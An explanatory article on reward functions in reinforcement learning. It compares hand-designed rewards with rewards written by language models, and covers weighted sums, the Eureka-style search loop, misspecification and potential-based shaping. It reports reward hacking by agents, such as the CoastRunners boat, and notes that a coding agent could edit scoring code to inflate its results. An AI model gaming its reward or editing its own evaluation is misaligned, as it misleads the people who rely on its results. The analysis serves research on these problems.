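# How reward functions written by language models go wrong, and how they compare with hand-designed ones

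## Rewards as weighted sums, and why language models came to write them

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At every step, a piece of code called the reward function computes the reward as a number. For most of the field's history people wrote that code by hand. Since 2023 researchers have also had large language models write it, mostly for simulated robots. Some of these reward functions work better than the ones experts wrote, while others lead the robot to learn something nobody asked for.

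Researchers call the learning program the agent. Take a four-legged robot. Many times a second it receives measurements, such as its joint angles and the speed of its body, and responds with an action, usually a set of torques (turning forces) for its motors. The learned rule that turns measurements into actions is the policy. One attempt, from a starting position until the robot falls or time runs out, is an episode, and the total reward that the policy collects in an episode is the return. Most work discounts the return, so that early rewards count for more than late ones:

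G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ is the reward at the next, and the discount factor γ is a number a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

Learning to walk involves far more falls than a physical robot could withstand, so nearly all training happens in a simulator, a program that calculates how the robot's body would move. The usual learning algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps towards actions that brought more return than expected. PPO optimises whatever reward function it is given, so a mistake in that function affects how the robot learns to behave.

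### The terms and their weights

The simplest reward for a robot that should walk to a door is 1 if it gets there and 0 otherwise. The trouble is that an untrained robot flails on the floor and never reaches the door by chance, which leaves it nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards that guide the learning, a practice they call reward shaping. In robotics the result is usually a weighted sum:

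R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is a reward term, a measured quantity such as forward velocity, and each w is the weight that multiplies it before the terms are added. A term with a minus sign is a penalty. The reward in *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025), a study of four-legged walking, has this form. Its task terms reward the robot for following a commanded speed and turning rate, and its "style" terms discourage rocking, heavy torques and abrupt actions.

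Four kinds of term turn up again and again in rewards for walking and running.

The velocity term rewards the task itself. In some reward functions it grows with forward speed. The Farama Foundation maintains a standard set of benchmark environments, including one in which a simulated humanoid's goal is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. The foundation's documentation lists weights of 1.25 on forward velocity and 0.1 on the penalty for actions. Other designers reward the robot for matching a target speed. *Visual CPG-RL* (2022), a study of a four-legged robot that walks by sight, uses exp(−error²/0.25), which equals 1 for a perfect match, about 0.37 when the robot is off by half a metre per second, and about 0.02 when it is off by a full metre per second.

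Designers add a balance term because a robot that dives onto its face also has forward velocity for a moment. In mujocolab's library of ready-made reward terms, the balance term takes the direction of gravity measured from the robot's body and adds the squares of its two sideways components. For a body tilted by an angle θ, the sum is sin²θ, which is 0 when the robot is upright, 0.25 at 30 degrees and 1 when it lies on its side. The sum is also 0 when the robot is exactly upside down, so a value of 0 doesn't guarantee that the robot is upright. Checking the height of the body as well helps.

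Deviation terms measure how far the robot strays from a course or from a normal posture. The reward for turning on the spot in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (2026), for example, includes a penalty on sideways drift. *Co-design of Embodied Neural Intelligence via Constrained Evolution* (2022) compares the direction of the creature's head with the direction of the target and gives the full reward for direction once the projection of one onto the other reaches 0.8, which allows an error of up to about 37 degrees if the vectors have length 1. For posture, the mujocolab term compares each joint with its default position. Designers want such terms because many ungainly movements can produce the same forward speed.

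Finally, the action term penalises effort. It may measure squared torque, electrical power, or the change from one action to the next, and designers add it to save energy and to stop the motors from jittering. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends starting with a weight of 0 and increasing it as needed.

Someone has to choose the weights, and the choice matters most when the terms conflict, because the weights set how much of one term is worth giving up for more of another. The robot in *Visual CPG-RL* trained on uneven ground, where it could not follow every velocity command at once. Its designers gave forward speed four times the weight of sideways speed, so that the policy would learn to prioritize the forward command.

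### Reward, fitness and intention

The intended behaviour is an idea in the designer's head, or at best a sentence such as "walk forward". The agent trains on the reward function. Many projects also score the finished policy with a separate fitness function, often a success rate or a speed. People easily confuse these three, and most problems with rewards arise where they differ.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the distinction between reward and fitness into a formal problem. Start with a learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments, and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history in an environment. Let the agent learn under each candidate reward. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

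r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the history of an agent that learned under r, F(h) is its fitness, and E means the average over environments. This is the reward design problem. There are two searches in it, one inside the other. The agent searches for a good policy given a reward, and the designer searches for a good reward given how the agent learns.

Using the fitness function itself as the reward doesn't always work best. Singh and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Among 3,240 reward functions, many beat every reward that depended on hunger alone, and all of these penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered. A penalty of 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1 worked best, and with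 some rewards the agent drank so often that it ate too little. A useful reward can therefore include terms for things the designer doesn't ultimately care about, but those terms do harm when their weights are wrong.

Misspecification is a flaw in the reward function that makes some unintended behaviour score at least as well as the intended one. Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward through such a flaw instead of doing the task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described a hackable objective as one with an easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". It gave the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so switches off its vision.

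The classic real case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributed such behaviour in general to misspecification of the task, not to any flaw in the algorithm.

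### How people design rewards

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, described careful hand design of rewards as common practice and locomotion as known for its sensitivity to the choice of reward. In practice, this design is largely trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function within the past year, half of them most recently for a robot. Twenty-two had refined the reward by trial and error, and fifteen had started from a reward function that someone else had written. The sample was small and came from two companies and two universities, but *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a review of published rewards for self-driving cars, also found trial and error to be pervasive.

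*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the best-known system for generating rewards, cites this survey for another widely repeated figure, that 89% of respondents called their rewards sub-optimal. That number does not appear in the survey. Respondents were asked whether they had seen suboptimal behaviour after training, and they could tick several answers. Four ticked "no", which leaves at most 20 of 24, or 83%. The 89% may come from counting ticks instead of people, since 31 of the 35 ticks were for some form of "yes". Many of those ticks concerned learning that had stalled, which some respondents had dealt with by changing the algorithm. Seven people reported an agent exploiting a loophole in the reward, so the relevant figure for reward hacking is 29%.

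Designers often add one term to repair the effect of another. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), the robot earned its main reward at the end of an episode, for being at a target location, but it incurred penalties for torque, collisions and abrupt actions throughout. Because these penalties were larger when the robot walked than when it stood still, the designers added a small penalty for waiting far from the target.

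Booth and colleagues also gave 30 participants, mostly graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning, an hour to train the best agent they could in a version of the hunger-and-thirst grid world. The reward function had only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. 53% of participants submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong for at least some placements of the food and water.

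The usual reason was that participants (83% of them) ranked the four states by how good each seemed and forgot that the agent adds rewards up over time. One of them assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 1 to being neither, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at nearly every step without any risk, so the best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat. One toy problem doesn't show how often professionals make this mistake on real robots, but it does show that the mistake can happen without complicated code.

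Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions for the same grid world by how well agents performed under them, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07). A reward tuned by hand is therefore partly tuned to the algorithm and settings used at the time, which matters for any comparison between human and machine designers.

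### From judging behaviour to writing code

This trial and error is slow and requires someone who knows both the robot and the learning algorithm. Language models looked like a way to hand over part of the work, though they did not write reward functions in the first attempts. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 as a judge. A user described the desired behaviour in words or gave a few examples. During training, the model read a text account of what the agent had done and answered whether it fitted the description. A small program then converted the answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

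The tasks were bargaining and negotiation games, in which a user might want an agent that rejects any offer below 30% of the money. Agents trained this way matched the user's objective more accurately than agents trained on the baseline rewards, by 35% on average. One example was enough if it came with an explanation. Without the explanation, the accuracy of the model's judgements fell by about 32% on average. The method suits qualities that are hard to express as a formula, such as being a "versatile" negotiator. It works less well for robots, because a walking robot needs a reward many times a second and each judgement requires a query to the model.

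Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, moved the language model to the start of the process. They reasoned that reward terms, like people's instructions, describe the outcome of a movement ("stand up") rather than motor torques. People wrote the terms in advance, such as the difference between the body's height and a target height. GPT-4 first filled in a template that described the motion in plain English, then translated the description into code that set the targets and weights. A planner then maximised the sum by continually recalculating the robot's movements, without reinforcement learning. The system reliably handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a method in which the model combined ready-made skills.

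However, the model could only choose among terms that people had already written, and *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes such rewards as lacking precision in low-level control. In Eureka, Ma and colleagues removed the template. They gave GPT-4 the source code of the simulated environment and a sentence describing the task, and it wrote the whole reward function in Python, inventing the terms as well as the weights. The system then trained policies on many such drafts and had the model revise the best one.

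Many of the reward functions that language models wrote were still weighted sums. An example from Ma and colleagues, for a robot hand that must rotate an object to a target orientation, ends in 0.5 times a rotation reward, plus 0.3 times a reward for keeping the fingertips close, minus 0.2 times a penalty on the object's spin. Anyone who reads Python can follow it, which is an advantage over a judge that answers yes or no. But the penalty starts when the spin speed passes 0.5 and then shrinks exponentially as the speed rises. It takes about 0.12 off the reward at a speed of 0.6, and about 0.001 at 1.5. Above the threshold, the function therefore penalizes faster spins less, which is presumably the opposite of what a term named "angular velocity penalty" was meant to do.

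## How a language model writes, scores and revises a reward

Most systems that generate rewards are variations on the loop that Ma and colleagues built for Eureka. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, the system trains a policy on each, and the fitness function scores the results. GPT-4 then receives the best of the 16, with a summary of its training, and writes 16 revisions. After five rounds, the search returns the highest-scoring reward it has found. Because a search can get stuck on a mediocre design, Ma and colleagues run five independent searches per task. This produces 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 candidate rewards, each of which needs a training run if its code works.

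### What the model reads

Before GPT-4 sees the environment's source code, a script cuts it down to the part that computes the robot's observations, which saves money and keeps the prompt short. The excerpt leaves out the fitness function and the rest of the environment's definition. For the simulated humanoid, it comes with the instruction "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible".

The model has to guess anything the excerpt doesn't specify. In one humanoid reward, GPT-4 assumed that the first of three velocity values was the forward speed, although the excerpt doesn't show the target's direction. The guess was evidently right, since the robot's score rose along with that term, but the code would also have run without errors if the guess had been wrong.

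The task description can also be wrong. Ma and colleagues used the benchmarks' official descriptions where they could, but two of these contradict the task names. DoorCloseInward is described as opening a closed door, and DoorOpenInward as closing an open one. The fitness functions match the names, counting the first task as solved when a distance between door handles falls below 0.5 and the second when it exceeds 0.5. A model that followed the descriptions exactly would therefore score badly on both tasks.

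The rest of the prompt is general advice. The reward function must return each term separately as well as the total, which makes the later feedback possible. The model may squash a term with an exponential, but must give that term its own "temperature", a constant that sets how sharply the exponential responds. To guard against invented measurements, the function must use only inputs that the environment provides. No rule requires the model to check that a penalty grows with what it is supposed to penalise, or to look for ways of scoring well without doing the task.

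### Sixteen drafts, one training run each

Some drafts crash, but 16 independent drafts are unlikely to all crash. If half of all drafts failed, the chance that all 16 would fail is 1 in 65,536. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, the first batch contained at least one reward function that ran. Discarding the drafts that crash does not remove reward functions that run but measure the wrong thing.

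Each surviving draft then gets one training run with PPO at the benchmark's default settings. In Ma and colleagues' published worked examples, a draft's score is the highest value the fitness function reached at any checkpoint of that run. Only the final reward gets five runs. Training results depend partly on chance, so picking the best of 16 single runs partly selects for luck.

One of those examples shows how little the score reveals about a particular term. A robot hand had to turn an object to a target orientation, and the first reward had a single term, for being close to that orientation. It scored 9.29. GPT-4 then added a penalty for "large angular velocities", an earlier form of the spin penalty described in the previous section. It has the same flaw, which is that it barely penalizes fast spinning. The score still rose to 10.43, which gave no sign that the new term was flawed.

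The gain of 1.14 may not mean much either. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained policies for the same task on the benchmark's hand-designed reward with five random seeds, and the standard deviation of the scores was 1.23.

The search can't correct a fitness function that doesn't measure what the task requires. In the Kettle task, two robot hands must pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The fitness function checks whether the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket but doesn't measure the water. A policy that held the spout there without tipping the kettle would count as a full success, and so would the reward function used to train it.

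### Reward reflection

A single score doesn't tell the model which term to change. Eureka therefore reports the value of every term at ten points during training, with the maximum, mean and minimum, next to the fitness score and the average length of an episode. Ma and colleagues call this summary reward reflection. Three rules for reading it come with the numbers:

- If success stays near zero, the model must rewrite the whole reward function.
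- If a term's values barely change, the learning algorithm "is not able to optimize this component as it is written", and the model may rescale, rewrite or discard it.
- If one term is much larger than the others, the model must rescale it.

All three rules concern whether the learning algorithm can make progress on the terms. The model gets little evidence about whether the terms describe the right behaviour, because it never sees the robot move. A table of averages can't show whether a humanoid runs normally or hops on one leg.

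The second rule can also misfire. In the second round of a humanoid search, GPT-4 wrote a reward with two terms, both with a weight of 1:

R = exp(v) + exp(h)

where v is the forward speed and h is the height of the torso. During training the speed term grew from about 1 to more than 200, while the height term stayed between 3.02 and 3.33. GPT-4 concluded that the height term had "little impact on the learning process". But those values correspond to a torso height of roughly 1.1 to 1.2 metres throughout training, so the term may have been flat because the robot was already holding its torso up. A balance term that has done its job looks the same in this summary as one that has no effect, and under the rule the model could have deleted it.

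Instead, GPT-4 raised both temperatures, to 5 and 10, and added a penalty on the size a of the actions:

R = exp(v/5) + exp(h/10) − exp(a/5)

GPT-4 described the change as balancing the terms, and the change did bring their sizes closer together. If the robot is running at 5 metres per second and its torso sinks from 1.2 to 0.6 metres, it now has to run about 0.12 metres per second faster to make up the lost reward, compared with 0.01 under the old reward. Height still counts for very little, but the score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

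The labels in the summary were also unreliable. The humanoid's fitness score measures progress towards a target, but the summary listed it as "consecutive_successes". For the robot hand, it listed a count of consecutive successes as "success_rate", and the value rose above 9. GPT-4 still improved both rewards, presumably because the only information it needed was that higher scores were better.

To find out how much the summary helps, Ma and colleagues removed the values of the individual terms and gave GPT-4 only the fitness score over time. The average normalised score fell by 28.6%, on a scale where 0 is the result of training directly on the fitness function and 1 is the result of the benchmark's hand-designed reward. The drop was larger for robots with many joints and sensors. The experiment is good evidence that these values help the model raise the fitness score, but it can't show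 that they help it find rewards closer to what people meant, because Ma and colleagues judged the results by that same score.

Revision also helps, beyond the benefit of writing more candidates. When Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write 32 first drafts, the best one did worse than the best reward from two rounds of 16, with revision between them.

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refined Large Language Model as Automated Reward Function Designer*, built a similar loop. GPT-4 wrote one reward at a time and revised it up to five times. For feedback, it received measurements of the robot's behaviour that people had chosen for the task, such as average speed in each direction, body height and the size of the actions, rather than the values of the reward's own terms.

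Song and colleagues' four-legged robot had to run straight ahead at 2 metres per second or more. Under the first reward, it mostly kept its balance but ran too slowly, and it succeeded in 10% of trials. GPT-4 gave forward speed more weight and added a penalty on large actions, which raised success to 90%. The robot still moved aggressively, so GPT-4 then increased the penalties on large actions and sideways drift, and success reached 98%. GPT-4 could respond to the aggressive movement because someone had decided in advance to measure the size of the actions. Song and colleagues acknowledge that qualities such as gait are hard to quantify and often need a person to step in.

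### Letting people watch

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) includes a person in the process. Unlike in Eureka, experts write a compact description of the environment for the model in the style of Python classes, listing for example a chair, its position and the robot's grippers. This takes more human work than an automatic excerpt, but it lets the experts explain what each quantity means. The prompt also lists useful mathematical functions and can include one verified reward function from a similar task. If the generated code crashes, the model is given the error message and tries again, which cut the error rate from 10% to almost zero.

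When given an example from another task, GPT-4 tended to divide a task into stages, such as approaching a cube, grasping it and lifting it, and to give a different reward in each stage. Without an example, it was more likely to combine everything in a single sum, which worked less well. But in a door-opening task, the reward written with an example left out the term for the door's movement, and the robot learned more slowly than with the reward written without one.

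After each round of training, a user watches videos of the robot and comments in ordinary language, without seeing the code. For example, the instruction "control the Ant to lie down" (the Ant is a simulated four-legged robot) doesn't specify which side should face up. One user asked for the torso to be the other way up, and the next reward produced that, without anyone having to define the difference in a fitness score beforehand.

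Comments also helped with stacking one cube on another. When the first reward came from a prompt with an example, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%. The improvement was smaller when the first reward was poor. Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves. They commented only on what an ordinary user would see, but they knew much more about rewards than most users do.

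### Searching a tree of rewards

Automated designs have focused on a different weakness of Eureka, which is that each new prompt contains only the best reward from the previous round and the reflection on it. If a round's best reward is worse than the previous round's, Eureka keeps the older reward as its provisional answer but continues the search from the newer one.

Gao and colleagues store every reward in a tree. Each node holds a reward function, a short statement of the idea behind it, its score and its training feedback, and its children are revisions of it. To decide which reward to revise next, the system starts at the root and moves at each level to the child with the highest value of

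q + λ(√(2 ln(N₁ + 1) / N₂) + s)

The first part, q, reflects the scores of the reward and its descendants, so a weak reward that led to a strong one can still have a high q. N₁ and N₂ count the visits to the parent and the child, and the square root gives more weight to branches that the search has rarely tried. The factor λ starts at 0.4 and shrinks towards zero, which shifts the search from exploring to refining.

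The remaining quantity, s, comes from the language model. The model predicts how an expert would carry out the task, then rates how well the reward function matches that prediction, on a scale from −1 to 1. This is one of the few steps in these systems that addresses what a reward means, but the rating is based only on the code, not on the trained robot, and its influence shrinks as λ does. Gao and colleagues introduced it because early rewards for hard tasks often all score near zero, so the scores can't guide the search.

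Once the system has chosen a node, the model writes eight new rewards in five ways. It changes the reward's terms, changes only the numbers, combines the reward with high-scoring ones from elsewhere in the tree, reasons from the sequence of revisions that led to it, or tries a different structure. When the code runs, the model rewrites the statement of the idea to match what the code does. On a task in which a robot hand turns an object, leaving out these statements altogether reduced the score by 35%.

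Gao and colleagues take the format of the training feedback from Eureka, and as in Eureka, training the policies takes the most computation. They allowed 80 candidate rewards for each simpler task, which took about 9 hours on four graphics cards, and 512 for each task with two robot hands, which took about 40 hours. On one walking task, the calls to the language model cost 32 cents in total, compared with 18 cents for Eureka.

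### What is current in 2026

The newest systems keep much of the 2023 design. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) still uses five rounds of 16 candidates and chooses among them by the task's own score. It replaces the single prompt with three roles: one proposes unusual rewards, one makes cautious repairs, and one combines good rewards. All three draw on a pool of the five best rewards found so far.

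On a task that rewards running speed, increasing the pool from five to 16 lowered the score from 7.26 to 3.84, because the system picked weaker rewards to build on. A longer search raised the score from 4.83 after one round to 7.26 after five and 7.68 after seven. But a longer search also has more chances to find a reward that exploits a gap in the fitness function, and no one could tell from the scores that this had happened.

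Li, Tan and Wang (2026) drop most of the fixed search procedure in *Beyond Scripted Search*, published in September. In tree searches on seven tasks, they found that 77% of 684 candidates neither improved the best score nor appeared in a later prompt, so the model learned nothing from most of the compute-intensive training runs. Their system uses a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. The agent can read any earlier reward, training curve or error message, chooses which to read, and keeps notes on possible causes of failure. A complete history helps here, whereas a larger pool hurt in R²E, perhaps because the agent can learn from a failed reward without having to build on it.

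Some agents now also use videos. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes one that evaluates videos of the trained policy alongside the reward logs. Selecting rewards by a numerical task score is still common, however. Giving an agent access to files creates a new risk, because an agent that could edit the scoring code could raise its score without improving the reward. Li and colleagues therefore run the scoring outside the agent's environment, so the agent can't alter the recorded results.

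*ENPIRE* (2026) applies a similar restriction in work on physical robots. In one example, an agent had to write a reward function that detects from camera images whether a zip tie is fastened. People supplied a few minutes of labelled successes and failures. The agent could study its mistakes but could not train on the test examples or change the scoring. The score depended on whether the reward function agreed with people who could see the zip tie, so it was closer to measuring the intended result than a distance between a spout and a bucket is.

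## Why a weighted sum can favour the wrong behaviour

The weights in a reward function determine how much of one term a policy can give up for a gain in another and still increase its total reward. If velocity has a weight of 0.5 and balance a weight of 0.2, a policy earns more reward if it gains 0.1 in velocity and loses less than 0.25 in balance. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all the weights doubles every return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This is true whether a person or a language model chose the weights.

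### An example with four terms

This example uses invented scores to show how easily the ranking of behaviours changes. A robot is meant to run, but it could also stand still or hop forward on both legs. Each behaviour has a score for velocity, balance, deviation and action. The reward adds the first two terms and subtracts the other two. The last three columns give the total reward under three sets of weights, each listed in the same order as the terms.

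| Behaviour | Velocity | Balance | Deviation | Action | 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.05, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | **0.40** | 0.60 |
| Run | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.32 | **0.68** |
| Two-legged hop | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | **0.52** | 0.34 | 0.66 |

Hopping scores highest when half the weight is on velocity, even though that seems a natural choice for a robot that should run. More weight on balance and the penalties makes standing still the highest-scoring policy. Running scores highest only with the last set of weights, where its lead is just 0.02.

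Running scores 0.1 higher than the two-legged hop on balance and 0.1 lower on each of the other three terms, so it wins only if the balance weight is larger than the other three weights combined. It beats standing still only if four times the velocity weight is larger than the sum of the balance weight, the deviation weight and three times the action weight. Some weights meet both conditions, but a designer who thinks running is mainly about speed has little reason to try them.

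A one-legged hop might score 0.85, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6. It equals running on three terms and is slightly faster, so its reward is higher by 0.05 times the velocity weight. No set of positive weights can make running win, because the reward function doesn't measure what distinguishes running from hopping on one leg. A new term could fix this, but a designer would only know to add it after noticing the hop. If the term gave 1 for alternating the feet and 0 for hopping, any weight above 0.015 would put running ahead under the last set of weights.

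*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly about language models, describes this kind of problem as compression. A reward reduces many features of behaviour to one number, so behaviours that people would judge very differently can receive the same score.

Sometimes no choice of weights selects the intended behaviour, even when the terms are right. Suppose sprinting scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety, standing still scores 0 and 1, and a careful jog scores 0.45 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the jog always earns 0.45, while the better of sprinting and standing earns at least 0.5. The designer may prefer the jog because it is the only option that doesn't score 0 on either term, but a weighted sum can't express that preference. Multiplying the two terms can, since the jog then earns about 0.2 and the others earn 0.

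### Scales and curves

The weights alone don't show how much each term matters. When two policies are compared, the difference between their returns is

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

where each d is the difference between the two policies' totals for that term. A term can therefore be large and have no influence on the ranking, if every policy collects about the same amount of it. A term with a tiny weight can also dominate. If 12 motors each produce 20 newton-metres of torque, the sum of the squares is 4,800, and a weight of 0.001 turns this into a penalty of 4.8 per step. Next to a velocity term that never exceeds 1, that is a strong reason to stand still.

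Exponentials keep terms within a fixed range, but they create flat regions where the reward barely changes. The four-legged robot that walks by sight has the velocity term exp(−error²/0.25). If the command is 2 metres per second and the robot is standing still, the term is about 0.0000001. Speeding up to 0.1 metres per second adds less than a millionth, so almost any penalty on effort outweighs the gain. Running at full speed may still be the best policy, but an algorithm that learns through small improvements has little to guide it there.

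The shape of the curve also affects which movements score well. A robot that is always 0.5 metres per second too slow earns 0.37 per step. One that perfectly matches the command half the time and is off by a full metre per second the other half has the same average error, but earns an average of 0.51 per step. The exponential therefore favours lurching over a steady, moderate error, whereas a penalty equal to the squared error would favour the steady robot.

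### Rewards that accumulate over time

Because the agent adds up rewards, a small bonus that it can collect at every step may be worth more than a large one that it can collect only once. Suppose that a robot gets a reward of M for walking through a door, which ends the episode, and that the designer adds a bonus b for each step it spends near the door. A robot that waits there forever collects

b + γb + γ²b + … = b / (1 − γ)

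Waiting beats going through immediately if b is greater than (1 − γ)M. With γ = 0.99, a per-step bonus of just over 1% of the final reward is enough. Without discounting, waiting for T steps earns bT, so in longer episodes a smaller bonus can make waiting the better choice. Researchers have measured a related problem, called reward flooding, in generated rewards for grid worlds.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses an example with three states to show how bad the outcome can be. An agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state that carries a penalty of 1, reaches a goal state with a reward of M, and then returns to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state.

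Suppose M is 20 and each wait lasts 100 steps on average. An agent that keeps going for the goal earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designer replaces the cost of the intermediate state with a reward of 1 to encourage progress. Going for the goal now earns about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1. The agent therefore stays, which earns −1 per step under the original reward, the worst possible result.

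Marklund and colleagues proved a general version for this three-state environment. They mixed a fixed share of each state's value (the future reward expected from it) into its reward. However small the share, the best policy under the mixed reward is the worst one under the true reward if M is large enough and the waits are long enough. They expect similar trouble wherever the agent can't return often to the real goal but can easily stay at a step on the way, though they did not prove this for other environments.

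Bonuses for staying upright raise a related problem, because in many simulations a fall ends the episode. Let a robot earn a survival bonus b per step by standing still, without ever falling. If it runs, it earns an extra g per step but falls with probability p at each step. The expected returns are

standing: b / (1 − γ)

running: (b + g) / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Running is better only if g exceeds bγp/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of falling at each step, g must exceed 0.99b. If the survival bonus is 2, running must add more than 1.98 per step. Early in training, when the robot falls often, the threshold is much higher.

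If the penalties outweigh the positive terms, the best policy can instead be to fall over as quickly as possible. A robot that loses 0.1 per step will lose about 10 over 1,000 steps, after discounting, but only 0.1 if it falls immediately. Adding a constant to every step's reward can therefore change the best policy when the robot can end the episode itself, though not when all episodes have the same length.

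### Shaping with a guarantee

There is a form of bonus that avoids these traps. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, started from a potential, Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state, such as a rough estimate of how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent is paid for reaching a more promising state and has to pay the amount back when it leaves. Over T steps, with discounting, everything in between cancels and the extra rewards add up to

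γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. If the potential is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. What remains depends only on where the agent started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

Suppose the potential is 1 near the door and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.99. Entering the area near the door adds 0.99 to the reward, each step spent there subtracts 0.01, and leaving subtracts 1. If the robot starts further away and waits near the door forever, its discounted extra reward adds up to zero, the same as if it had never approached. Unlike with an ordinary bonus, the robot gains nothing by waiting, but it still gets an early reward for approaching the door.

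If the potential is also 1 in the doorway and the episode ends there, the robot keeps the bonus. It would also keep the bonus if it ended the episode by falling over near the door, so the bonus would reward falling there. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this condition comes from later work, not the 1999 theorem.

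Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a bonus for moving between states can't be written as a difference in potential, there is some environment and some original reward for which every policy that is optimal with the bonus is suboptimal without it. Whether such a bonus is safe therefore depends on the environment, and somebody has to check. The generated reward for the robot hand described earlier gives a bonus at every step for keeping the fingertips close to the object. That may work well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

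Some researchers now generate potentials instead of bonuses. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images to help produce the potential. If the model misjudges a state, the error can slow learning, but the ranking of policies stays the same as long as the potential is zero at the end of each episode. This holds even if the potential changes during training, so the system can keep improving its estimates.

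The guarantee that a potential-based bonus leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't hold for every extension of the method. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 proposal for converting any bonus into a potential-based one, and a 2022 finding that the conversion can change the best policy. The 2022 researchers proposed shrinking the bonus during training instead, so that none remains at the end.

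A more basic limit is that potential-based shaping preserves whatever behaviour the original reward favours, even if it is the wrong behaviour. If a one-legged hop is the best way to move under the original reward, it will still be the best after shaping. Many terms in a walking reward, such as torque penalties, are also meant to change which policy is best rather than to guide learning towards some other goal, so giving them a potential-based form would defeat their purpose.

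### When two reward functions disagree

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a simplified reward can leave out details without ranking a worse policy above a better one. Two reward functions are hackable under the paper's definition if some policy A has a higher expected return than some policy B under one function and a lower expected return under the other. If one function is the true reward and the other is the proxy used for training, switching from one of these policies to the other can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return.

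The main theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. The reward at each step may depend on what happens in that step but not on earlier steps. The set of policies must contain an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every policy that differs from it only by small changes in action probabilities. Under these conditions, if two reward functions are unhackable and neither gives all policies the same return, they must rank all the policies identically, so no proxy can be simpler than the true reward without sometimes being misleading.

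The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward function defines the direction in which expected return rises fastest. Unless two reward functions define the same direction, some small step raises expected return under one and lowers it under the other. This remains true when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because each of these sets contains policies from which a small enough step in any direction stays within the set.

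When the number of policies is finite, a reward function can sometimes be simplified without harm. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse plan above a better one. But a proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

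Even the harmless proxy can rank two behaviours in the wrong order once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic with probability one half earns 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy but 1 under the true reward.

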